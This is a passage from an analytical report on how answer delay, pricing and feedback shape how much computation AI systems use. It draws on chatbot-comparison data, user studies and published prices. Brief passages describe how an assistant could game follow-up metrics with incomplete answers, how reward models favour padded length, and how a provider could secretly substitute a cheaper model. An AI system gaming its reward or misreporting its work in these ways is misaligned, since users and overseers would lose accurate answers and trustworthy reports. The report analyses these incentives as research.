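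*Slower Feels Smarter?* (Tabacof, 2025) repeats a claim from a conference talk that a half-second delay reduced Google's repeat traffic by 20 per cent. That is over 30 times Brutlag's figure for a delay almost as long, so the talk presumably described a different measure or experiment. In similar tests at Microsoft's search engine Bing, described in DBTA's trade-press article *Experiments in Web Search Performance*, people took almost two seconds longer to respond to a page that arrived one second late.

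When an AI model reasons before answering, users have some reason to treat a delay as a sign of effort, because the model takes longer when it does more work. By contrast, few people would expect a slow search page to contain better links.

### Separating the wait from the answer

Long answers take longer to write, hard questions tend to get long answers, and models that reason at length are often slow but give good answers. Simply comparing people who waited different lengths of time would therefore not separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the answer.

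*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) addresses this problem with records from compar:IA, a website where the French Ministry of Culture lets the public compare chatbots. A visitor types a question, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can then vote for one, declare a tie, give either answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or ask both models another question.

Congestion makes it possible to separate the effect of delay from the effect of content in the website's records. When the company that runs a model has too few free machines on a given day, everyone who questions that model that day waits longer, whatever they ask. Chen and colleagues first worked out how long each model usually took, in a given month, to produce a given amount of text and reasoning. They call the remaining variation in an answer's time its slowness. For each visitor, they calculated the average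 slowness of the same model's answers to everyone else that day and used it to predict how slow the visitor's own answer would be. They also compared models within the same day, since busy days might attract different visitors.

The predicted part of the delay doesn't depend on the visitor's own question, so if visitors are less likely to continue when that part is high, the wait is the likely cause. This assumes that a model's congestion is unrelated to who visits and what they ask, and that it affects visitors only through the wait. The records support the first assumption, since questions weren't longer and visitors weren't more experienced on congested days. The second is less certain, because models produced somewhat less reasoning text on those days and the overloaded server may also have slowed other parts of the website.

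In 324,029 conversations, 23.1 per cent of visitors asked a second question. Each doubling of the wait for the first answers reduced that share by about 1.3 percentage points, based on all the variation in waiting times. Using only the variation due to congestion gives a similar figure, about 1.4 points, but its margin of error extends almost to zero. Congestion typically changed the wait by only about 10 per cent, so it is a weak test of the effect of doubling the wait.

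Most of the loss came from the slowest answers. Chen and colleagues sorted the conversations into ten equal groups by slowness. In the fastest eight, whose median waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds, visitors were about equally likely to continue. Compared with the fastest group, visitors were 0.9 points less likely to continue in the ninth group, where the median wait was 55 seconds, and 3.6 points less likely in the slowest, where it was 111 seconds. This drop looks like one of Miller's steps, although at a much longer delay than he had in mind.

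A slow first answer had no detectable effect on whether the visitor returned to the website within a week. But later in a conversation, among visitors who had already asked a second question, doubling the wait reduced the chance that they would ask a third by about 2.6 percentage points, from 51.2 per cent. The estimate based on congestion is smaller and too imprecise to confirm this effect.

People who visit compar:IA know they are testing models. To find out whether delay also matters in ordinary use, Chen and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of conversations that people let researchers record in return for free access to ChatGPT. Their sample contains about 4.4 million replies from April 2023 to July 2025, with a median wait of six seconds. They measured congestion by the hour and compared only models in use during the same hour.

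When a reply took roughly 2.7 times as long as usual, users were 1.3 percentage points less likely to send another message, from an average of 39.2 per cent. The estimate based on congestion is a drop of 1.8 points. Users who continued took nearly a fifth longer to send their next message. Bing's users also slowed down when the search engine was slower.

In the WildChat data, the effect of congestion comes mainly from later replies and from the older GPT-3.5 models. For GPT-4-class models, the estimate is 1.3 points in the opposite direction, with a margin of error that includes zero. The data therefore don't show that congestion delays drove away users of the newer models.

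The pattern across wait lengths also differed from the one in compar:IA. Compared with the fastest tenth of replies, the second-fastest tenth reduced the chance of another message by 1.4 percentage points, and the slowest tenth by 2.2. More than half of the loss therefore occurred as soon as replies stopped being nearly immediate.

### What votes reward

The delays that reduced follow-up questions on compar:IA had no detectable effect on votes. In 80,205 votes that picked a winner, an answer that took twice as long because of congestion won about 2 points less often, with a margin of error from 5.4 points less to 1.4 points more. That range rules out the possibility that slowness greatly helps an answer win, but not that it moderately hurts. A less strict comparison, which didn't account for which model appeared on the left, found a penalty of nearly 5 points.

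Votes measure delay poorly because they compare two answers, and a delay that affects both doesn't change which one is better. On compar:IA, neither answer appears until both models have started writing. A model that is slow to start therefore delays the other model's answer too, and the visitor can't tell which model caused the delay.

Voters chose an answer with twice as much text about 10 percentage points more often, even though longer answers generally take more computation and time to write. Reactions to individual answers were slightly more sensitive to delay than votes were. When an answer took twice as long as usual, the share of visitors giving it a thumbs-up was about 0.2 percentage points lower, and the share giving it a thumbs-down was about 0.2 points higher. On average, 6.0 per cent of visitors gave a thumbs-up and 2.8 per cent gave a thumbs-down.

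The way an answer appeared on the screen had a much larger effect. Chatbots usually stream their answers, displaying the text as the model writes it. In March 2026, to save money, compar:IA began storing answers to opening questions. If a model had recently answered the same question, the website randomly chose whether to generate a new answer or show a stored one.

The designers intended the stored text to appear in about 15 pieces, as if the model were writing it, but a software fault cut short the pauses between them. The median stored answer took 0.3 seconds to appear in full, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new one. This gave Chen and colleagues a natural experiment on what happens when a chatbot answers almost instantly.

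Visitors preferred new answers to stored ones, even though the new ones were slower. When a stored answer competed with a new one and visitors picked a winner, they chose the stored answer 22 per cent of the time. Among answers to the same question, being stored lowered an answer's chance of winning by about 26 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received decisive votes both when streamed as a model first wrote them and when the website later showed the stored copy all at once. On average, the same text won 57 per cent of its decisive votes when streamed and 29 per cent when shown at once, so the wording can't explain the difference. Voters could also attach labels to explain their choice. When the text appeared at once, they were 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call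 it incorrect.

When a stored answer appeared instantly beside one that was still streaming, its thumbs-up rate was 3.0 points lower than a new answer's would have been. When both answers were stored, the rate for each was 1.4 points lower. So the contrast explains part of the penalty, but people judged instant answers more harshly even without a streamed answer for comparison.

These results come from questions that several people asked in exactly the same words. Many of the questions were short, such as a request for the capital of France, and the ten most common account for 62 per cent of the answers in the analysis. The estimated penalty was larger for long answers than for short ones, but the trend with length isn't statistically clear.

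A stored answer takes almost no computation and appears almost immediately, so people who cared only about good text and speed should have preferred it. An operator who relied on these votes would conclude that generating the same text again was worth the money. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether stored answers do better when they appear at a readable pace. This could still save computation, but users would have to wait for text that was already available.

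Showing a stored answer had no detectable effect on whether visitors asked another question. Only 8.8 per cent of visitors in this part of the study asked one, partly because many of the questions were short or set as assignments. This result doesn't show that immediate and streamed answers keep people in a longer conversation equally well.

### Ratings after a longer wait

Tan and colleagues set a chatbot to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before showing the first word of each answer, then stream the rest at the same speed for everyone. Their 240 paid participants each used it to complete three tasks. Some produced new material, such as a slogan, while others gave advice, for instance on a choice between a promotion and a new job.

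After the last task, participants rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9-second waits and 6.11 after 20-second waits. Usefulness averaged 6.19 after 2-second waits and 6.44 after 9-second waits, but the 20-second group did not differ reliably from either. The wait had no detectable effect on ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding or trustworthiness. The same model produced all the answers, so the differences in thoughtfulness and usefulness probably came from the delay.

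About 27 per cent of participants noticed a delay at 2 seconds, 66 per cent at 9 seconds and 82 per cent at 20 seconds. Of the 140 who noticed one, about 45 per cent said it made little or no difference, and about 31 per cent thought the system was thinking or processing. A smaller number became frustrated or suspected a technical problem, and these reactions were more common after longer waits.

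Tan and colleagues found no effect of delay on how many prompts people sent or how often they copied and pasted text. This is consistent with the losses on compar:IA and WildChat, because participants had to complete all three tasks to earn their fee. They also sent only five or six prompts each on average, so waiting 20 seconds instead of 2 added less than two minutes to a session that typically lasted 25 minutes. Even so, 12 participants, seven of them in the 20-second group, said the delay had changed how they used the chatbot, for example by making them put more information into each prompt.

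A field experiment by the software company Intercom also found that delay could improve feedback. The company's AI agent, Fin, answers customer-support questions for other businesses. In late 2024, Intercom added delays of 5, 10, 15 or 20 seconds to a random tenth of Fin's conversations. Tabacof, a scientist at the company, reports that people clicked a button to say the last answer had helped in a larger share of conversations with the longer delays, by about 0.4 percentage points. Negative feedback didn't increase, and satisfaction surveys showed no clear change.

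Intercom's main measure, the resolution rate, rose by up to 2 points, but this doesn't show that people were happier. The measure includes "assumed resolutions", in which someone receives an answer, gives no feedback and doesn't ask for a human. A person who gets tired of waiting and leaves can be counted as a resolution. Tabacof had expected delay to increase these cases, and they account for most of the rise. Intercom charges its business customers by the number of resolutions, so it could earn money from a user who had given up.

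The increase in clicks on the button is more persuasive, because people who leave without responding can't account for it. Tabacof says two further experiments, one with an older and much faster bot, had similar results. But all this evidence comes from a company's report on its own product. Intercom also kept making Fin faster, reasoning that its business customers would rather give their users the best possible experience than gain a slightly higher resolution rate.

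In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people described personal problems to a chatbot. Some saw a short "thinking" message for five seconds, in which the chatbot said it intended to be supportive or to rely on expert knowledge. Others saw no such message and didn't have the extra wait. The chatbot followed the same instructions for its final advice in every group.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the chatbot scored 55.6 for empathy with the supportive message and 45.8 without a message. Its score for understanding and trust was 71.6 with the message about expertise and 61.7 without a message. People's desire to use the chatbot again and their ratings of its competence did not differ reliably between the groups. Because the groups that saw a message also waited longer, Cox and colleagues can't tell how much of the differences came from the wait and how much from the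 message.

The message could also backfire. Some participants expected more personal or detailed advice after reading it and were disappointed when the advice was basic. One complained that the thinking took too long.

### Why visible work earns credit

In 2011, Ryan Buell and Michael Norton used the term "labour illusion" for people's tendency to value a service more when they see signs of the effort behind it, even if the result is the same. Chen and colleagues report that in Buell and Norton's experiments with simulated travel and dating websites, people who watched the website display its search while they waited valued the service more than people who got identical results immediately.

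People valued the service more when it showed them its search, but the number of sites it searched made no difference. When Buell and Norton showed the same work over waits of 10 to 60 seconds, people tended to value the service less as the wait grew. At every wait length, they preferred the service that displayed its work.

This fits the votes on compar:IA, where streaming helped an answer but slower streaming did not. In 2020, however, Emir Efendić and colleagues found that when an algorithm was slow to make a prediction, people judged the prediction less accurate and relied on it less. People took slowness as a sign of effort, but they thought prediction should be easy for an algorithm, so the extra effort gave them no reason to trust the result.

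People's expectations about the task can reconcile these findings. A pause may seem appropriate when a chatbot is weighing a career decision, but suspicious when it is doing a calculation that should be easy for a computer. Chen and colleagues cite research in which observers judging other people's decisions preferred the amount of thought to match the difficulty of the decision. If this explanation is right, the same ten-second delay could raise ratings for one request and lower them for another.

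Streaming may also help because it makes text easier to read. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment on AI writing tools in which people rated text highest for quality when it appeared slightly faster than average reading speed. People may skim a long answer that appears all at once and miss things, which could explain why voters called the same text incomplete.

To distinguish between the two explanations, Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which the same answer either appears at a readable pace or arrives mostly in a burst at the end. Half of the readers would learn that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model does. This information should weaken the effect of streaming if people value it as a sign of effort, but should make little difference if streaming mainly makes text easier to read.

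In another of Intercom's experiments, detailed updates on what Fin was doing slightly reduced the share of people who said its answer had helped. Tabacof suggests that the delays worked because they made replies seem more human or effortful, and the updates may have spoiled that impression. Cox and colleagues' messages, which expressed care or expertise rather than describing the system's steps, had a more favourable effect.

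### Which reactions reflect the cost of waiting?

Whether delay appears to help or harm depends largely on what the researchers measured:

| Reaction | Effect of a longer wait | What it would encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings after a set of tasks (Tan and colleagues) | Higher at 9 seconds than at 2, with no clear gain after that | A short delay |
| Clicks to say an answer helped (Tabacof) | Up by about 0.4 points | A longer delay |
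| Votes between two streamed answers (Chen and colleagues) | No detectable change | Neither speed nor delay |
| Follow-up questions (Chen and colleagues) | Down by about 1.3 points per doubling | Speed |
| Searches per day (Brutlag) | Down by 0.2 to 0.6 per cent for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds | Speed |

Ratings mostly measure what people think of an answer once they have it. The wait is over by then, and people may even count it in the answer's favour. Continuing the conversation, however, means risking another wait, so someone can rate a slow answer highly and still decide not to ask another question.

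Of these reactions, continued use is the best candidate for a signal of how much delay harms users, because people tend to stop using a system when the wait grows. Ratings would often reward longer waits when delays are short, such as 9 seconds instead of 2, even if the answer was no better. Votes would provide little or no information about delay, and they would encourage more computation because voters prefer longer answers.

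Even continued use reflects waiting unevenly. Suppose that each doubling of reasoning time improved an assistant's answers enough to raise follow-up questions by one point. On compar:IA, that gain would outweigh the effect of the longer wait except among the slowest fifth of answers. There, each doubling of the wait lowers follow-up questions by about 3.5 points, so longer reasoning would reduce them overall. Judging an assistant by follow-up questions would therefore do little to discourage long reasoning until its answers were already slow.

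On WildChat, the largest loss came at the shortest delays, so an assistant there would gain most by keeping its replies nearly instant. Beyond that point, it would lose comparatively little by taking longer. A delay penalty based on one service could therefore be badly wrong for another. It could also become outdated, since Tan and colleagues expect people to interpret delays differently as they get used to faster models.

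Continued use is also an ambiguous sign of satisfaction. Google treated more searches as evidence that people were happier, while Intercom assumed that many people who stopped writing had solved their problem. If a delay makes people give up, Google's measure falls and Intercom's rises. Neither interpretation is always right, because people may leave when they have what they need or ask again because the first answer was poor. An assistant judged only by how many follow-up questions people ask could do well by giving incomplete answers.

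Measuring whether people return on later days avoids some of this ambiguity, since someone who got a complete answer has a reason to come back. But the effect of delay on this measure may be very small. Chen and colleagues couldn't detect one in about 320,000 conversations, and Google's 400-millisecond delay reduced daily searches by less than 1 per cent. A service with far fewer users might never be able to measure how a second of waiting affects whether they return.

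Operators may also deliberately remove the effect of delay from user feedback. After its experiments, Intercom began adding a delay to faster versions of Fin when comparing them with slower ones, so that it could judge the answers separately from their speed. Chen and colleagues recommend that websites like compar:IA show every answer in the same way if they want to compare only the text. These adjustments make it fairer to compare answers, but the resulting scores no longer reflect how waiting affects users. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest reporting follow-up rates alongside votes.

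## Which computing costs do users not feel as delay?

An operator that knew exactly how much its users mind waiting would still need to know whether the wait rises and falls with the cost of computing. Published prices are rough evidence on this, because large AI companies charge by the token and often sell the same model at several speeds.

User feedback has its best chance when one person watches one model write a short answer. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a million output tokens from Claude Opus 5.5 at $20, and a million from its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 at 50 cents. OpenAI charges $50 for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship. Suppose that each model writes 50 tokens a second, an invented figure, and that the person's time is worth $30 an hour. An hour of writing is then 180,000 tokens. If the price of those tokens stands for the cost of running the machine, the overuse formula gives:

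| Model | Tokens, per hour | Computation, as a multiple of the best amount | Loss, as a share of the best answer's full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.09 | 1.003 | under 0.001% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $3.60 | 1.12 | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $9.00 | 1.30 | 4% |

An operator of the small model can safely leave computation out of the reward. The loss is minor for Opus too, and probably smaller than the figure in the table, because prices normally include some profit. But these figures depend heavily on what the person's time is worth. At $5 an hour instead of $30, an agent running on Opus would do 1.72 times the best amount of computation, and the loss would be 18 per cent.

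### Paying more to wait less

Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a service that runs the same model up to 2.5 times as fast, with no change in its abilities. The text appears faster once it starts, but the wait for the first token stays about the same. OpenAI sells a fast mode as well, and both companies give a discount to customers who can wait. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, fast mode doubles the standard price and batch processing halves it. These are the prices in dollars per million output tokens:

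| Model | Batch | Standard | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 50 | 100 |

OpenAI processes batch requests within 24 hours, and the same text from the same model can cost four times as much if it arrives sooner. An agent that could choose between the slow and fast services, and learned only from users' reactions to delay, would always pick the fast one.

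Paying for faster output would sometimes be right. At 50 tokens a second, Opus 5.5 takes 20 seconds to write a 1,000-token answer. Fast mode cuts that to 8 seconds and adds 2 cents to the price of the output. Saving 12 seconds for 2 cents is worthwhile for anyone whose time is worth more than $6 an hour.

Fast mode also makes delay a weaker guide to how long the answer should be. The model writes 2.5 times as many tokens an hour at twice the price per token, so an hour of its output costs $18 instead of $3.60, while an hour of the person's time still costs $30. An agent trained only on the person's impatience would compute 1.6 times the best amount, and the loss would rise from 0.7 to 13 per cent.

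OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast* describes a still faster service, which runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens a second. OpenAI lists this model's standard output at $20 per million tokens, so an hour of continuous output would cost $54 before any premium for speed. That is more than an hour of the waiting person's time costs. OpenAI adds that its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, and that Ultrafast lets them go through several rounds in one working day. Total computation can therefore go up even as each wait gets shorter.

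Prices are an imperfect measure of what speed costs the provider. When Anthropic introduced fast mode for Opus 4.6, it charged up to six times the standard rate for the same 2.5-fold gain in speed, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed at a steep 6x markup*. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Fast mode* page lists fast output at $150 per million tokens for Opus 4.7 and $50 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic may have found a cheaper way to serve these models quickly, or it may have first charged what its most eager customers would pay. At the original markup, saving 12 seconds on a 1,000-token answer cost 12.5 cents, which was worthwhile only for someone who valued their time at more than $37.50 an hour.

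### Many agents on one request

A service can also shorten the wait by running several agents at once. The user then waits only for the slowest one, but the operator pays for them all. If four agents finish after 40, 45, 50 and 120 seconds, the user waits 120 seconds for work that takes 255 seconds of machine time.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a service that answers complicated questions by searching the web. A lead agent plans the research and starts three to five subagents, each of which uses several tools at the same time. This parallel work cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 per cent compared with searching one step at a time. Single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. Going from one agent to several therefore nearly quadruples the tokens, even when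 it makes the wait much shorter. The time and token figures have different baselines, so they don't show exactly how many extra tokens are used for each minute saved.

The extra tokens improved the answers. On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, the multi-agent system outperformed a single agent by 90.2 per cent. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information on the web, token use accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that such systems make economic sense only for tasks valuable enough to justify their cost.

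The agents were poor at recognising those tasks. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions and kept searching after they had enough results. Anthropic's engineers wrote limits into the lead agent's instructions: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. The company also had a language model grade the system's work, partly on whether it had used its tools a reasonable number of times. So Anthropic controlled computation with hand-written limits and an explicit check on effort, rather than relying on users' reactions.

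OpenAI lets customers choose parallel work through "ultra", a setting it introduced with GPT-5.6 as a way to finish complex tasks faster by coordinating several agents. According to OpenAI's *Builders guide to GPT-5.6*, a primary agent hands out parts of the task and combines the results. The news site AlgeriaTech reports that ultra uses four subagents by default and increases token use about fourfold. Vaughan (2026), in a programmer's blog post titled *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off*, reports OpenAI's result that ultra raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 88.8 to 91.9 per cent. In a later version of the post, Vaughan estimates that ultra uses 6 to 12 times as many tokens as a standard session, but his ranges, 50,000 to 150,000 tokens for a standard session and 300,000 to 900,000 for ultra, differ by a factor of six at both ends.

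Even by the lower estimate, each additional success takes as many tokens as nearly 100 standard runs. Over 100 tasks, quadrupling the tokens adds the equivalent of 300 standard runs and solves about three more tasks. Trying the standard setting first and using ultra only on the 11 or so tasks that fail would take the equivalent of about 145 standard runs instead of 400. It would solve as many tasks, provided something could reliably detect the failures and ultra solved everything the standard setting did. But the user would wait for two runs on the failed tasks, so a reward based on delay would count against this arrangement even though it uses fewer tokens.

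But ultra may not always shorten the wait. In *My Experience with 5.6 Ultra Mode*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a customer praises the model's abilities but complains that it has become much slower, especially in ultra mode, with many tasks taking hours even when fast mode is on. This is one customer's experience, without a timed comparison on the same task, so it doesn't show whether ultra is usually slower. If it is, users' impatience would discourage some of this computation.

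Delay gives even less guidance when an agent makes many attempts at the same task in parallel and keeps the best result, because the user waits about as long for eight hundred attempts as for eight. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) cites research showing that repeated attempts solve more problems, but with diminishing returns. Suppose that each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, and that a test can identify a correct answer. Four attempts then succeed 76 per cent of the time, and sixteen succeed 99.7 per cent of the time. If a correct answer is worth a dollar and each attempt costs 2 cents, the best number of attempts is eight, because the ninth adds only 1.7 cents of expected value.

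### Work that nobody is waiting for

Delay is the poorest measure of computing cost when agents run in the background. Soni's September 2026 Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, gives Anthropic's own count of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. At that scale, people can't be waiting for each one to finish.

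Anthropic's price list gives a rough idea of what such a fleet uses. In its example, an hour-long programming session with Opus 5.5 that reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000 costs 58 cents, of which 50 cents is for tokens and 8 cents is for running time. If each of the 30,000 agents used only that much, the fleet would cost $17,400 an hour at list prices. Anthropic doesn't pay list prices for its own agents, but they may also use far more tokens than the one in the example. An agent that wrote continuously at 50 tokens a second would produce 180,000 tokens in the hour, and its session would cost $3.88. Both sessions last an hour, so even someone waiting for them to finish would notice no difference in delay.

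Some of the computation also serves people other than the user who assigned the task. Anthropic screens every action before its agents carry it out. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August, or about 45 an hour for each running agent, and the screening blocked about one in 47,000. A user who cared only about finishing quickly would see these checks only as delay, if they noticed them at all.

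A user who won't look at the results until morning doesn't care whether the agent finishes at three or at seven, so an agent judged by its user's reactions has a reason to use the whole night. In the earlier example of a background task, waiting cost 5 cents an hour. At Anthropic's batch price, an agent writing 50 tokens a second uses $1.80 worth of tokens an hour, so by the overuse formula it would compute 37 times the best amount. Real agents would usually stop well before that because they had run out of useful things to try, not because the user was impatient.

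Su separates these costs in a model of personal agents that keep an account, a mailbox and a memory and work for their owner over weeks. The cost of a task is:

C = p·n + λL + c·v

The token cost is p·n, where p is the price of a token and n is the number of tokens. The delay cost is λ·L, where L is the time taken and λ is the cost to the owner of each unit of delay. The cost of checking the result at level v is c·v. For background work λ can be zero, which removes the delay cost and leaves the other two unchanged.

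In an experiment with 240 runs on 60 tasks, Su used a policy that gave an agent more resources when they seemed likely to help. On the hardest group of tasks, success rose from 60 to 100 per cent, but the tokens cost 4.8 times as much. Su judges such spending by the return per unit of cost. By that measure, the extra spending is justified only if it makes success at least 4.8 times as likely, which is possible only if the agent succeeds less than 21 per cent of the time to begin with. This test is too strict for valuable tasks. If success is worth $10 and the cheap attempt costs 10 cents, the policy gains $4 on average for an extra 38 cents. An owner who never waits for the agent still needs to know the gain and the extra cost to decide whether to use the policy, and can't learn either from the delay.

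Benchmarks have often left out the same costs. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Alignment Between Agents, Humans, and Environment*, treat staying within limits on money and time as a separate requirement from doing what users intend. Of the 19 agent benchmarks they reviewed, 13 did not measure resource use, and the other six counted only actions or steps, regardless of how much computation each one took.

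### Reused prompts and stored answers

Reusing a stored answer shortens the user's wait and lowers the operator's bill, but visitors to compar:IA judged stored answers harshly when they appeared immediately.

Providers more commonly store the results of processing a prompt and generate a new answer each time. Otherwise, the model would have to reprocess the whole conversation before each reply. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges a twentieth of the normal input price for stored text. If 40,000 of the 50,000 tokens read in the hour-long session come from storage, the bill falls from 58 to about 43 cents. The saving is modest because the model still has to generate 15,000 tokens.

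Reusing stored text also shortens the wait, but not in proportion to the money it saves. The cheaper kind of storage lasts five minutes. If a user with 40,000 tokens of conversation replies within that time, reusing those tokens costs 0.8 cents. If the user replies later, the model has to read and store them again, which costs 20 cents. The user may notice that the answer starts slightly later, but can't tell from the pause that the cost was 25 times higher.

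Switching to a faster service halfway through a conversation has a similar hidden cost, since the user feels only the speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for Claude Code, its programming tool, explains that fast and standard mode store text separately, so the first fast reply incurs the full fast price for the whole conversation. With Opus 5.5 and 100,000 tokens of history, that is 80 cents, while reusing the stored text at standard speed would cost 2 cents. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, the switch has to save more than a minute and a half of waiting to be worth it.

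### Flat fees and metered tokens

How customers pay determines whether they have any reason to care about computation they don't feel as delay. Under a flat subscription, one more request is free until the subscriber reaches a quota, which acts as a compute budget. Vaughan reports that ultra mode could use up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes and a weekly quota in 90 minutes. If the allowance renews five hours after work begins, a subscriber who exhausts it in 20 minutes has to wait another 4 hours and 40 minutes. A quota can therefore turn excessive computation into a very noticeable delay. But the delay comes long after the answers that caused it, and training that credits each rating to a single answer wouldn't connect them.

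An example with invented figures shows why a provider might prefer a quota to a higher fee. Out of 100 subscribers, 95 each use $10 worth of computing a month and the other five each use $500 worth. The average is $34.50, so a monthly fee of $40 covers it. If longer-running agents double what the five heavy users consume, the average rises to $59.50. The provider could raise everyone's fee by half or limit the five heavy users. It wouldn't learn of the problem from ratings, since those five are probably very happy with the service.

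Anthropic's flat fee covers computing at standard speed but excludes fast mode, an expensive service. Subscribers pay for fast mode by the token, with credits, even if they have unused allowance, so customers who want a shorter wait see a price for it. OpenAI also bills by the token for some agent work in ChatGPT Work and Codex, including tokens used by automations and by workers to which an agent delegates.

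A price per token changes behaviour only if the person making the request cares about the bill, and in a company the employer pays it while the employee waits for the response. Anthropic keeps fast mode off for business customers until an account owner turns it on, and lets them require employees to choose it again in every session. Its guide recommends this requirement for controlling costs where people run several sessions at once.

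A user usually rates an answer when they read it and sees the bill later, if at all. The rating can't reflect the cost unless the program displays it next to the answer. Mohammadi and colleagues' remark that end users can't directly observe cost therefore applies to many people who pay by the token, as well as to those who pay a flat fee.

The two ways of paying also give the provider opposite incentives. Under a flat fee, the provider makes more profit by generating fewer tokens. Longer answers bring in more revenue when users pay per token, so a provider that trained its model to increase revenue would have a reason to encourage padding.

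### Can customers check the count?

A customer who pays by the token needs to know how many tokens the model used. Anthropic's API returns the token counts with each response, along with a field showing whether the model ran in fast or standard mode. The customer can multiply the counts by the published prices to check the bill.

Checking the token counts is harder. An example record in Anthropic's price list, for a request with one web search, shows 105 tokens of ordinary input, 6,039 tokens of output and more than 14,000 tokens of stored text written or reused. At Opus 5.5 prices, this comes to about 17 cents, of which the 105 tokens account for less than a twentieth of a cent. Some of the text may not come from the customer. If a customer lets the model operate a web browser, for example, Anthropic adds about 6,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions to the request, which cost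 2.6 cents the first time with Opus 5.5. Anthropic publishes this figure and offers a tool for estimating the count in advance, but the customer still relies on Anthropic's own measurement.

Customers can check the provider's count of text they can see, but not of any reasoning or subagent work the provider hides. The customer who complained about ultra mode recalled being able to open each subagent in the interface when using an earlier model and a manual setup. Claude Code subscribers can see their monthly spending on credits, but that total doesn't separate fast mode from other use. Business customers who pay for the API can get a breakdown by speed.

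A correct token count doesn't prove that the seller ran the model the customer paid for. Su discusses work by Saig and colleagues showing that a provider paid by the token can secretly use a cheaper model and keep the difference. They design contracts that remove this incentive by tying payment to the measured quality of the output. Delay doesn't help the customer detect the substitution, because a cheaper model is often faster, and users who dislike waiting might welcome the change.

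### Electricity and other people's servers

Unless a provider sells tokens for less than their electricity costs, its prices also put an upper limit on the energy a request can use. A thousand output tokens from Opus 5.5 cost 1 cent at the batch price, so if electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, generating them can use at most 100 watt-hours. Haiku 5.5 tokens cost a fortieth as much, which lowers the limit to 2.5 watt-hours. Actual use should be far below both limits, because the price also has to cover chips, buildings and staff. These limits are only for generating the answer. They exclude reading the prompt, which is priced separately, as well as training the model, manufacturing the hardware and running the user's device.

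For short requests, the ceiling supports the case for ignoring energy. Suppose generating electricity does as much damage to other people as the electricity costs. The harm from the 1,000 tokens of Opus output is then at most 1 cent and probably much less, while a user whose time is worth $30 an hour loses about 17 cents by waiting 20 seconds for them. A background agent writing the same text does the same damage, but nobody is waiting for it, so delay doesn't limit how much it writes.

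Agents also use computers that belong to neither the user nor the AI company. If an agent saves its work to GitHub, which stores much of the world's software, fifty times instead of five, the user barely waits any longer, but GitHub has to store and process all fifty changes. GitHub handled roughly a billion commits (saved changes to code) in all of 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world needs a plan to hit the brakes*. By the middle of 2026 it was handling 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year, and its chief operating officer said the company was "pushing incredibly hard" to add capacity. Claude Code made 2.6 million commits a week, or 4.5 per cent of the public ones, so it explains only a small part of the growth.

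The Next Web reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of it. A programmer whose agent produces three versions of a change overnight may be pleased with all three, but the colleague who has to read them isn't asked to rate the agent.

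## Can training on user feedback teach a system how much to compute?

A user's annoyance at a slow answer can change how a system behaves only if someone records it, turns it into a reward and trains the system on that reward. Information about computation can get lost at any of these steps, depending on the kind of feedback.

### Judges who never waited

The standard way to train a chatbot on people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer shows annotators two finished answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that predicts how much people would like an answer, and then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give an objective of this form:

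E[r(x, y)] − β·D

The score r depends on the prompt x and the text of the answer y. D measures how far training has moved the chatbot from its original behaviour, and β sets how much that counts. Nothing in the formula depends on time, so two identical answers to the same prompt get the same score even if one took a second to produce and the other followed an hour of hidden reasoning. An annotator who reads stored answers hasn't waited for them to be produced.

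Recording waiting times would help only if the two answers took different times to arrive. Reward models commonly assume that answer A beats answer B with this probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Only the difference between the two answers' scores matters, so a delay shared by both cancels out. Votes on compar:IA showed no detectable effect of delay even when one answer was slower than the other.

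Annotators can see how long an answer is, and they tend to prefer longer ones. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarises the evidence. In 2024, Singhal and colleagues found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement RLHF brings over the previous training stage, in which a model imitates example answers. GPT-4 also favoured longer answers when it replaced human judges. De Sabbata and colleagues note that ordinary reward models also lead language models to produce longer chains of reasoning.

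A preference for longer answers rewards the chatbot for writing more tokens. Only the β term in the objective limits this, and it penalises any departure from the original model, whether or not that departure uses more computation. In an experiment in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning increased the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a test of chat quality.

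### Removing the preference for length

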